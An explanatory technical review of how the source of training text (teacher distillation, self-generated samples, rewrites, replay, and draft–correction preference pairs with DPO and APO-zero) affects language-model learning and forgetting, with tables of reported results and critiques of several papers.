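Developers often use distillation, which trains a small reasoning model, the student, on worked solutions from a stronger one, the teacher. These solutions are usually independent of the student's drafts. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that neither a teacher's size nor its reasoning scores reliably predicted how much a student improved. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the smaller QwQ-32B did. GPT-OSS, a more distant family of models, often produced worse students too. A similar level of ability wasn't enough either, since a weak teacher could fail to help a stronger student.

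*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a similar limit when students learn to match a teacher's predictions. As the teacher improved, the student improved at first and then got worse, because it could not imitate the better teacher closely enough to benefit. The KL divergence between student and teacher kept growing throughout.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) provides the clearest case, comparing two teachers with nearly equal accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%) built from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The second had extra training to keep its reasoning short. With this terse teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because the teacher skipped steps that the student still needed. The teacher's preferences guide the student token by token during reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply exactly to SFT on finished solutions.

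*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues in which small student models learned more from the shorter solutions of weaker teachers than from a frontier model's long ones. Together with the previous result, this suggests that the right length depends on which steps the student can work out for itself.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that, in experiments with the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the benefits of a better teacher could outweigh the difficulty of imitating it. Much of the benefit came from the additional training data that stronger teachers made available, not only from better individual solutions. The paper recommends first checking that distillation improves on the untrained student, then choosing the better-performing teacher if the candidates differ substantially.

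This conflicts with the other findings less than it seems to, because the paper studies tasks that the student can't do after pretraining alone, such as those that depend on a company's private data. A student that lacks the necessary information can gain more from an unfamiliar answer than one that already solves most problems its own way.

### Problems the model cannot solve

*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) names these two situations. The researchers sample eight answers to each problem from both teacher and student. If the student never succeeds and the teacher sometimes does, they call it a knowledge gap. If the student succeeds, but less often than the teacher, they call it a precision gap. They hypothesise that a student with a knowledge gap needs to discover correct choices, while one with a precision gap needs targeted correction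 that preserves what it already does well. Eight samples are a rough test, because a student that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all eight about two times in three.

The choice between edits and outside answers depends on whether the draft is close enough to a good answer for the reviser to get there. Edits can fix gaps in knowledge as well as precision. CodeGen-Mono had failed all 30 attempts at every exercise in its training set, but it still learned from the repairs because a person had supplied the missing knowledge in the edit or the comment.

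A usable correction often isn't available. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reviser produced a passing program less often when a comment addressed more bugs. Some drafts also take the wrong approach. If a program searches every possible route across a map, correcting individual lines won't make it fast enough for a large city, while an independent program might use a method that the model would never have tried. Training on independent answers can work better even when usable corrections exist, as it did when researchers ran SFT on data from CLAIR, a method that pairs drafts with corrections.

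A reviser can also use an outside answer to decide what to edit. In *InT* (Intervention Training), Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model its own failed solution to a mathematics problem along with a reference solution. The model compared them, found its first error and wrote one replacement step. The researchers discarded any replacement steps that gave away the final answer, then trained the model on its original reasoning up to the error, followed by the new step.

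To see whether the new steps helped, they took 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each and sampled 32 continuations per problem, starting from different points in its failed solutions.

| Continuing from | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| A replacement step written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
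| A replacement step written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Most of the improvement depended on the reference solution, so the knowledge came from outside the model even though the model wrote the edit itself. Yang and colleagues report that, with a strong base model and about 1,000 examples, this approach used reference solutions more effectively than alternatives such as training on them directly. It also kept the trained model's reasoning closer to what the base model would have written. The final gain of nearly 14% on a benchmark of olympiad-level problems came after further training with reinforcement learning, so it overstates what the edits achieved alone.

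Replacing one step often didn't lead to a correct solution. When a model with 30 billion parameters wrote the replacements, the smaller model solved 101 of the 334 problems at least once. When the researchers built their final training set from 4,048 problems, the smaller model's own replacements led to a correct solution on only 1,076. The other 2,972 still had complete reference solutions, which a developer could train on directly, however unfamiliar they were.

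## Effects on abilities outside the training data

Training on unfamiliar reference solutions can improve a model's mathematics while making it worse at other tasks. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a chat model, Llama 2 7B, on GSM8K's solutions to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 29.4% to 31.9%. However, the share of general requests on which a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 66% to 23%. The model also became easier to manipulate, although the GSM8K solutions contain nothing about safety. When harmful requests included text designed to defeat its safety training, it responded safely 55% of the time, down from 89%.

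Much of the change from SFT on another author's text is probably in the model's habits of phrasing. These changes can spread to other prompts because habits such as how to begin, how much to explain and when to stop affect almost any answer. GSM8K's solutions are fairly terse, so a model that learned to be terse from them could do worse on general requests without losing any knowledge. The researchers also found that scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed, which would fit this explanation.

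### Measuring forgetting

Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing a model before and after training on tasks that the training data leaves out. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, define it as the average drop in accuracy over M such tasks:

drop = (1/M) Σⱼ [A(π₀, Tⱼ) − A(π, Tⱼ)].

A is accuracy, π₀ and π are the model before and after training, and Tⱼ is one of the other tasks. A negative drop means the model improved.

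An average score can hide a large drop on one task, and it covers only the abilities tested. A lower score also doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. The paper cites earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that models seemed to have lost.

### Fresh samples and stale ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues trained four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of three tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For each training task, they measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets.

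The SFT runs trained only on correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The RL runs used GRPO, which samples new answers from the target model at every step, and rewarded correct answers. The table shows gains on the target task and drops on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models.

| Model and target task | SFT: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
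| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction following better than GRPO did, but it damaged other abilities far more. After SFT on Countdown, a number puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on ordinary requests fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%. The drop to zero suggests that the model had begun to answer ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles.

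Besides getting its answers from a different source than SFT, GRPO usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and it weights each answer by how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when the Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers this way, also caused little forgetting. However, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's Countdown score by only 7.5 points, so the low forgetting in that case may be due to how little the model learned.

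Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a cleaner test on chemistry questions in *RL's Razor*. Training only on correct answers, repeatedly sampled from the model as it changed, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A contrastive objective that used correct and incorrect answers from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This suggests that sampling from the current model does more to limit forgetting than training on incorrect answers does.

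The samples seem to need refreshing during training, though. Chen, Razin and colleagues also tried "Self-SFT", in which they sampled five answers per prompt from the target model before training and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. These answers were as close to the starting model as correct answers can be on average, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. For the two smaller models, Self-SFT caused more forgetting than training on the 70B model's answers in three of six comparisons.

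The gradient account may explain why Self-SFT causes forgetting. A model's own samples give an expected update of zero only until training changes the model. The fixed samples are then off-policy, and repeating them keeps pulling the model towards one narrow set of answers. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its value reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the target task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

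Sampling new answers at every step takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tested "Iterative-SFT", in which the model generates new answers only at the start of each pass through the prompts and is then trained with SFT on the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, the two Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy they reached with the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an earlier RL run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

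To explain the difference, the researchers simulated a model as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT, which minimises KL(target‖model), moved probability away from the old curve to cover the new one, and the model's overlap with the old curve fell by 0.12. RL, which minimises KL(model‖target), moved the new curve into place and left the old one largely intact. But when the starting model had only one curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT (0.70 against 0.64), and with two curves RL also caused forgetting once the new task was far enough away.

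### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the shift in a model's outputs on the new task explains most forgetting, whichever algorithm a developer uses. They measure this shift as the average of KL(π₀‖π) over that task's prompts, where π₀ is the original model and π is the fine-tuned one. A developer can therefore measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

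In one study, researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They varied the settings for both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) so that a poor choice of learning rate wouldn't decide the comparison. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL lowered scores on six other benchmarks less than SFT did. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

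The relationship was stronger in a toy experiment. A small network learned to classify pictures of handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the right parity, so "4" and "8" were both correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothes. KL(π₀‖π) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the network's weights had moved.

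This task has many correct labellings, so the researchers could calculate the one closest to the original network's outputs. SFT on that labelling caused less forgetting than RL did. The choice of target answers therefore affects forgetting, and SFT does not inherently cause more of it than RL.

The mathematics also shows why filtering is a conservative way to get correct answers. Let Z be the model's pass rate, q the distribution of its passing answers, and s any other distribution that contains only passing answers. Since π₀ equals Zq on those answers,

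KL(s‖π₀) = KL(s‖q) − log Z.

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when s equals q. So no source of consistently correct answers can be closer to the model, measured in this direction, than the model's own filtered samples. Those samples are 0.69 nats from the model when it passes half the time and 3.0 nats when it passes one time in twenty. The best predictor of forgetting is KL divergence in the opposite direction to the one used in the proof, although in the toy experiment the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

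Chen, Razin and colleagues found a looser relationship. In their experiments, KL(π₀‖π) and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. These are the drops and KL divergences for the two smaller models:

| Model and target task | SFT: drop, KL | Self-SFT: drop, KL | GRPO: drop, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.2, 61.1 | 6.9, 52.4 | 1.6, 2.6 |
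| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9, 48.4 | 34.6, 39.3 | 0.3, 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2, 1254.7 | 25.3, 796.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2, 47.8 | 3.0, 25.0 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9, 9.2 | 14.0, 3.0 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5, 846.6 | 19.5, 896.1 | 0.9, 34.9 |

GRPO always has the smallest value of both measures. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six comparisons. The researchers estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and pooling tasks with such different scales lowers the correlation. Even so, KL divergence is much better here at separating RL from SFT than at ranking two sources of SFT data, and developers need that ranking to choose seed examples. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows why a larger shift on the new task damages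 old abilities.

### Rewriting outside answers

A developer who already has outside demonstrations can ask the target model to put them in its own words. Yang, Pang and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT. It reverses the usual order of editing, since it starts from an outside answer and uses the target model as the reviser:

1. The model receives the prompt and the original answer, with an instruction to use that answer as a guide and write its own.
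2. A simple test checks the result where possible. In mathematics, the final answer must match the original's.
3. If the rewrite fails, the original answer stays in the dataset.
4. SFT uses the prompt and the resulting answer, without the instruction or the guide.

GRAPE instead selects from existing answers without changing them. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. The last two columns give the share of safe responses to harmful requests with added attack text and the win rate on general requests.

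| Training answers | Tool use | Mathematics | Code | Safe under attack | General win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Tool use, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Tool use, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| Mathematics, original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| Mathematics, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
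| Code, original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Code, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

Rewriting fully restored the general win rate after training on tool use or mathematics. It was less effective at preserving tool use after training on code, which had improved the general win rate even without rewriting. The differences in code scores are small, since a fall from 13.4% to 9.8% is only six problems. In a separate test, performance improved across the tracked benchmarks as the researchers replaced more of the original answers with rewrites, which supports their explanation. They judged safety by searching responses for keywords, which is a crude test.

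*Mind the Gap* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more selective form of rewriting. In this method, as described in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model first tries to solve each problem itself and rewrites the expert's solution only if its own attempt fails. If the rewrite also fails, the expert's original solution serves as the fallback.

Wang and colleagues identify a weakness in both methods. The model writes its rewrite while looking at the expert's answer, so the result may be probable in that context but improbable given the question alone, which is all the model sees in training. They therefore use RL to train a rewriter, made by adding a small set of trainable weights to a frozen copy of the target model. For each problem, the rewriter produces ten candidates, and each earns the reward

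r = r_task (1 + λ₁ r_dist + λ₂ r_div).

The term r_task is 1 if the final answer is right and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepts the reasoning. Otherwise, both r_task and the whole reward are 0. The term r_dist is higher for rewrites to which the original model assigns a higher probability given only the question. The term r_div rewards a candidate for adding variety to the valid rewrites, and two constants λ set the weights of r_dist and r_div. The trained rewriter then prepares the SFT data, with the same fallback to original answers.

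Wang and colleagues ran all the methods on mathematics. Each pair below gives the average score on mathematics and then on general benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4, 27.3 | 18.9, 45.2 | 10.6, 40.5 |
| SFT on original solutions | 15.4, 22.6 | 21.8, 37.3 | 15.4, 32.8 |
| SDFT | 13.8, 23.8 | 19.8, 40.3 | 13.8, 35.4 |
| *Mind the Gap* | 12.9, 24.4 | 20.3, 40.4 | 14.6, 34.4 |
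| GRPO | 12.9, 25.9 | 19.8, 43.2 | 13.6, 36.3 |
| Learned rewriter | 15.1, 25.9 | 21.1, 43.2 | 16.5, 37.6 |

The learned rewriter kept most or all of the gain in mathematics and prevented more than half of the loss in general ability. Models trained with GRPO also lost general ability, particularly Mistral, so training on fresh samples doesn't always prevent forgetting.

The most informative result is that removing r_dist lowered the general score on Llama 3.2 3B from 43.2 to 39.4, slightly below SDFT's. This is good evidence that probability given the question alone matters. The learned rewriter's advantage over SDFT may also come partly from producing more usable rewrites. On that model, 75% of its attempts passed the checks, compared with 66% for SDFT, so fewer original solutions remained in its data. Training the rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for the SFT itself, but a rewriter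 trained on mathematics also worked well for medical questions on the same model.

Rewriting a demonstration can remove what made it useful. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SDFT and *Mind the Gap* improved mathematics scores less than the original solutions did on every model, which suggests that the rewrites lost some useful content. A model may drop a step that is too hard for it, or replace a careful method with a familiar one that reaches the same answer. Checking the final answer won't detect these changes. Nobody has compared DeepSeek's judgments of reasoning with human judgments. Rewrites from a fixed instruction may also lack variety. On the same model, removing the reward for variety lowered the mathematics score by about one point.

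Open-ended responses may have no final answer to check, so a rewrite could lose content unnoticed. For example, a model rewriting a pharmacist's advice on painkillers could keep the warning about the dose but omit the offer of something stronger. Because the original answer stays wherever the rewrite fails, the text least familiar to the model probably remains on the problems it finds hardest.

### Replaying earlier tasks

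Developers can also leave new demonstrations as they are and protect old abilities by mixing in examples from earlier tasks, a technique called replay. Ordinary replay uses the original reference answers. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replace these with the model's own answers. After training on each task, the current model answers prompts from all the earlier tasks. A program scores the answers using each task's own metric, and the researchers add the best ones to the next task's training data.

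The researchers trained models on eight tasks in sequence and measured forgetting by backward transfer:

BWT = 1/(N − 1) Σ_{i<N} (a_{i,N} − a_{i,i}).

Here N is the number of tasks, a_{i,i} is the score on task i just after the model learned it, and a_{i,N} is the score on task i after the model learned all N tasks. For Qwen 2.5 7B, BWT was −13.9 points without replay. Adding replay examples equal to 1% of the new task's data improved BWT to −4.3 points when those examples used reference answers and to −2.3 points when they used the model's own answers.

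In their abstract, the researchers claim that the on-policy distribution is the "active ingredient". They base this on a test at a 10% replay budget, in which they swapped the model's best answers for its worst:

| Replayed answers | BWT | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −1.37 | 66.08 |
| The model's highest-scoring answers | −0.65 | 65.92 |
| The model's lowest-scoring answers | −3.47 | 65.01 |

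In this test, however, being on-policy was not enough. The best and worst answers both came from the current model, so both were on-policy, but the worst ones did more harm than off-policy reference answers. The researchers acknowledge this later in the paper, where they call the filter for high scores "the decisive factor". The result isn't surprising, because replaying bad answers to old prompts teaches the model to do badly on the tasks that BWT measures.

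The comparison between the model's best answers and the reference answers is better evidence for an on-policy benefit, but because the model gives one answer per prompt, choosing its best answers also selects the prompts it handles well. A fairer test would replay reference answers to those same prompts. At this budget, ordinary replay also finished with a slightly higher average score.

The paper's main results need checking too. One version of the method rates answers by the model's own confidence. Its reported results for Qwen 3 8B are exactly 2.58 points above those for Qwen 2.5 7B on all eight tasks. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce the same gap on every task, so the Qwen 3 results are weak evidence that the findings replicate. The reported averages also don't match the individual task scores. Averaging those scores puts on-policy replay 0.6 points ahead of ordinary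 replay on Qwen 2.5 7B at the 1% budget, but the reported lead is 2.9 points.

### Mixing original and regenerated answers

For a university course project, a student varied the source of the answers more directly. The student took 6,000 everyday prompts with answers by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had Llama 3.2 1B answer the same prompts. Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers raised its scores for coherence and alignment, as judged by GPT-4o. Fine-tuning it on the GPT-4o and Claude answers left alignment about the same but made the model less coherent, and it sometimes restarted an answer halfway through.

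The student then mixed the two sets in steps of 20%. Coherence rose roughly linearly with the share of Llama's own answers, and passed the untrained model's score only when that share exceeded half. The result is more credible because GPT-4o had written some of the original answers, so any preference for its own style should have favoured them.

This result comes from only one small model, one judge and a short training run of eight passes. The original answers came from far more capable models, so the gap in style and ability was unusually wide. With longer training, the order might reverse. It is also unclear why unfiltered samples helped at all, since their expected first update is zero. The student suspected that training had made the model favour answers it already found likely.

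Different prompts may explain the contrast with Self-SFT, which did so much damage. Everyday requests exercise many abilities at once, while thousands of Countdown puzzles teach one format. Nobody has tested this by training the same model on its own answers to both kinds of prompt.

### Limiting damage and teaching the target behaviour

The experiments on forgetting mainly test whether training on text close to what the model itself would write does less damage to its other abilities, not whether such text teaches the target behaviour better. The evidence for less damage is strongest when the text stays close to the model's own writing as training changes the model. Training on a set of samples from the starting model, as in Self-SFT, can leave those other abilities with little protection.

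Training on text close to what a model would write itself may do less damage to its other abilities without teaching the target skill well. A model's unfiltered samples match its output distribution, and on average it learns nothing new from them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GRPO damaged general abilities less than SFT did on all three models but also taught less mathematics. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on values, filtered samples produced only weak results.

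Chen, Zhu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they compared on-policy replay with a different 2026 method also called SDFT, which penalises the model for moving away from a teacher copy of itself. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this SDFT had the best BWT, at −1.0, but scored only 27.8 on summarising meetings, compared with 59.2 for plain SFT. BWT compares a model's final score on a task with its score just after learning that task, so a model that never learns to summarise meetings can still have a good BWT because it has almost nothing to forget.

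## Pairing a draft with its correction

SFT on an edited answer does not use the draft, including the words the reviser rejected. A developer can instead keep both texts as a preference pair, as Meta did with Llama 3's edited answers, and train on the difference between them with a contrastive objective.

### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a widely used contrastive objective. Earlier methods trained a reward model on people's preferences, then used RL to increase the reward, with a KL penalty to keep the target model close to its starting point. DPO pursues the same goal without training a reward model or using RL.

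The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the model that best balances a reward r against the KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the model before preference training, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

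A standard model of preferences puts the probability that someone prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) drops out of the difference. Write r_w for β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)], which measures how much likelier the preferred answer has become since training began, and r_l for the same quantity for the rejected answer. The DPO loss is then

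−log σ(r_w − r_l),

and its gradient is

−β σ(r_l − r_w) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

A draft and its correction share every token before the first edit, so the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO loss. If a reviser's first change to a program is on line 41, DPO does not directly train the model on the first 40 lines, whereas SFT on the corrected program does.

At the first changed token, the two gradients also share the same context. For the painkiller edit, SFT raises the score of "No" and lowers the scores of "Yes" and "Please", the model's other likely openings. DPO raises the score of "No" and lowers that of "Yes" by equal amounts, and does not change the score of "Please". The words "a double dose" also appear in both answers, but they follow "No" in one and "Yes" in the other, so their gradient terms only partly cancel.

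Pairing the same draft with the from-scratch answer, "Please keep to the labelled dose; a pharmacist can suggest something stronger," removes almost all of this cancellation. The model can lower the loss by learning the referral, the opening "Please" or the use of semicolons. Once any of these has made r_w much larger than r_l, the factor σ(r_l − r_w) shrinks and training slows for every token in the pair, including "pharmacist". An irrelevant difference can therefore keep the model from learning much of the advice the developer wanted to teach.

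### Revisions and fresh answers in CLAIR

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). They took 32,000 prompts, sampled a draft answer to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had GPT-4-turbo revise it. The revision became the preferred answer and the draft the rejected one. For a second dataset, GPT-4-turbo answered the prompts without seeing the drafts, and the researchers paired these answers with the same drafts. In both datasets, therefore, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers and Llama wrote the rejected ones.

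In a third dataset, GPT-4-turbo chose the better of two Llama samples as the preferred answer. A fourth reused other models' answers, already judged, from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. About 80% of its preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The revisions were looser than the painkiller edit. GPT-4-turbo was told to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy whatever it didn't correct. In the paper's example, the draft miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision fixes the count but also adds a remark about the city's fame as a culinary capital. Revisions shared 43% of their distinct tokens with the drafts, compared with 24% for fresh answers. But two separate samples from Llama shared 39%, so by this measure a revision was only slightly closer to the draft than a second Llama sample was.

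The researchers trained Llama for 18 passes on each dataset with several losses, including their own APO-zero, which separately raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. They saved a copy after every pass and tested all 18 on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, which has June and August 2024 versions with different questions. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the best copy and the average copy. The last column gives the change in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over the two copies that did best on MixEval-Hard.

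| Preferred answers | Loss | June: best, average | August: best, average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | APO-zero | 7.65, 2.93 | 5.95, 4.39 | 5.08 |
| Revisions | DPO | 0.55, −1.68 | 5.05, 2.77 | 2.65 |
| Revisions | SFT | 0.65, −0.91 | 2.70, 0.92 | −0.47 |
| Fresh answers | APO-zero | −1.70, −2.72 | −4.85, −12.02 | 0.89 |
| Fresh answers | DPO | −5.00, −6.94 | −3.10, −4.40 | −2.89 |
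| Fresh answers | SFT | 2.45, 0.49 | 5.05, 2.73 | 6.99 |
| Judged Llama samples | APO-zero | 4.65, 0.02 | 5.35, 2.19 | 5.51 |
| Judged Llama samples | DPO | 4.00, 0.56 | 5.20, 2.71 | 4.98 |
| Judged Llama samples | APO-down | 3.65, 1.60 | 4.25, 3.06 | 7.63 |

With APO-zero, revisions beat fresh answers by 9.35 points on the June questions and 10.8 on the August ones. With SFT, fresh answers did better than revisions. The same fresh GPT-4-turbo answers that damaged the model under a contrastive loss improved it under SFT, which ignores the drafts. This is good evidence that the damage came from how the answers differed from the drafts, since bad answers should have hurt under SFT as well.

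The SFT figures should be read with some caution. On the June questions, the paper reports identical results for SFT on revisions and SFT on judged samples, which may be a copying error. The model fine-tuned on revisions also wrote answers about 6,100 characters longer than before on AlpacaEval, apparently because it no longer ended them reliably. The researchers cut training answers off at 512 tokens, and a model trained on few complete long answers may not learn where to end one.

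The revisions had advantages besides starting from a draft. GPT-4-turbo reasoned about how to improve each draft before revising it, and the researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much. The paper's equation for fresh answers includes only the prompt. If GPT-4-turbo had also reasoned before writing its fresh answers and kept them close to the drafts in length, the gap might have been smaller.

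The lead of revisions over judged samples is much less secure. The researchers picked the best of 18 copies using the same questions on which they reported its score, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Comparing averages instead, with the best loss for each dataset, cuts the lead on the June questions from 3.0 points to 1.3. On AlpacaEval 2, judged samples did better, at 7.63 against 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because it has known answers, while AlpacaEval relies on a model to judge responses. They also doubt that AlpacaEval can correct for length when a model never writes a short answer.

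The best revision-trained model gained 7.65 points, about 4 of which came from one source of 267 trivia questions, where its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On 231 academic multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Revised answers to other prompts are unlikely to have supplied that many trivia facts, so the model may have learned to state facts it already knew in a form the grader accepted.

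### How a preferred answer can become less likely

DPO did little for revisions on the June questions, gaining at most 0.55 points, possibly because its loss depends only on the gap between r_w and r_l. Training can widen that gap by making the preferred answer more likely, but it can also make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the loss does not determine which ones.

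*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) credits Pal and colleagues (2024) with observing that DPO can reduce accuracy on pairs that differ by only a small edit. To counter this, their method, Smaug, adds a term to the loss that keeps the preferred answer likely.

Raising the score of "No" and lowering the score of "Never" should make "No" more probable, so these two changes alone can't explain the problem. The model computes every token's score from the same list of numbers, h, which represents the text so far. Each token z has its own list, W_z, and its score is the inner product of the two lists, the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions. For a single-token answer, DPO moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, which changes the score of every token z in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩.

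Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for disagreement and the second for how common the word is in conversation. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 2). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction (0, 1), because their disagreement numbers are equal and cancel. Adding (0, 1) to h raises the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2, and leaves the score of "Never" unchanged.

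| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 60% | 41% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | 30% | 56% |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now 16 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times. But the model now usually says "Yes". The example ignores that training also updates the tokens' own lists.

Razin and colleagues produced the same effect in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and raised the probability of "Yes". In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Training models to prefer "Yes" to "No" also lowered the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, but the probability shifted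 to variants such as lowercase "yes", so the meaning stayed the same. A painkiller pair that replaces "Yes" with "No" resembles this harmless case more than the harmful one.

For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let H_w be the sum of the lists h at every position in the preferred answer, and H_l the same for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

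and a higher score predicts more displacement. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. In every model, a higher-scoring group lost more probability on its preferred answers. Edit distance, the measure that Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the losses.

That result doesn't rule out minimal edits as a cause. UltraFeedback's answers come from different models writing independently, so even its most similar pairs may differ far more than a draft and its correction. Pairs with a longer rejected answer tend to have high CHES scores, so this measure suggests that cutting text from a draft is riskier than adding to it.

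Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had each model generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The models already refused fairly often, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model determined which was preferred. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

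Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it but raised refusals less. High-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two harmful answers. Editing a harmful draft into a refusal therefore probably creates the safer kind of pair, while polishing the wording of a refusal creates the kind that caused the fall. This is inferred from the content of the pairs, since none of them came from editing.

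### What APO-zero anchors

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-zero to control the direction in which each answer moves. Its loss is

−σ(r_w) + σ(r_l),

and its gradient is

−β [δ(r_w) ∇log π(y_w|x) − δ(r_l) ∇log π(y_l|x)],

where δ(r) = σ(r)(1 − σ(r)). The function δ is largest at zero, where it is 0.25, and fades as r moves away in either direction.

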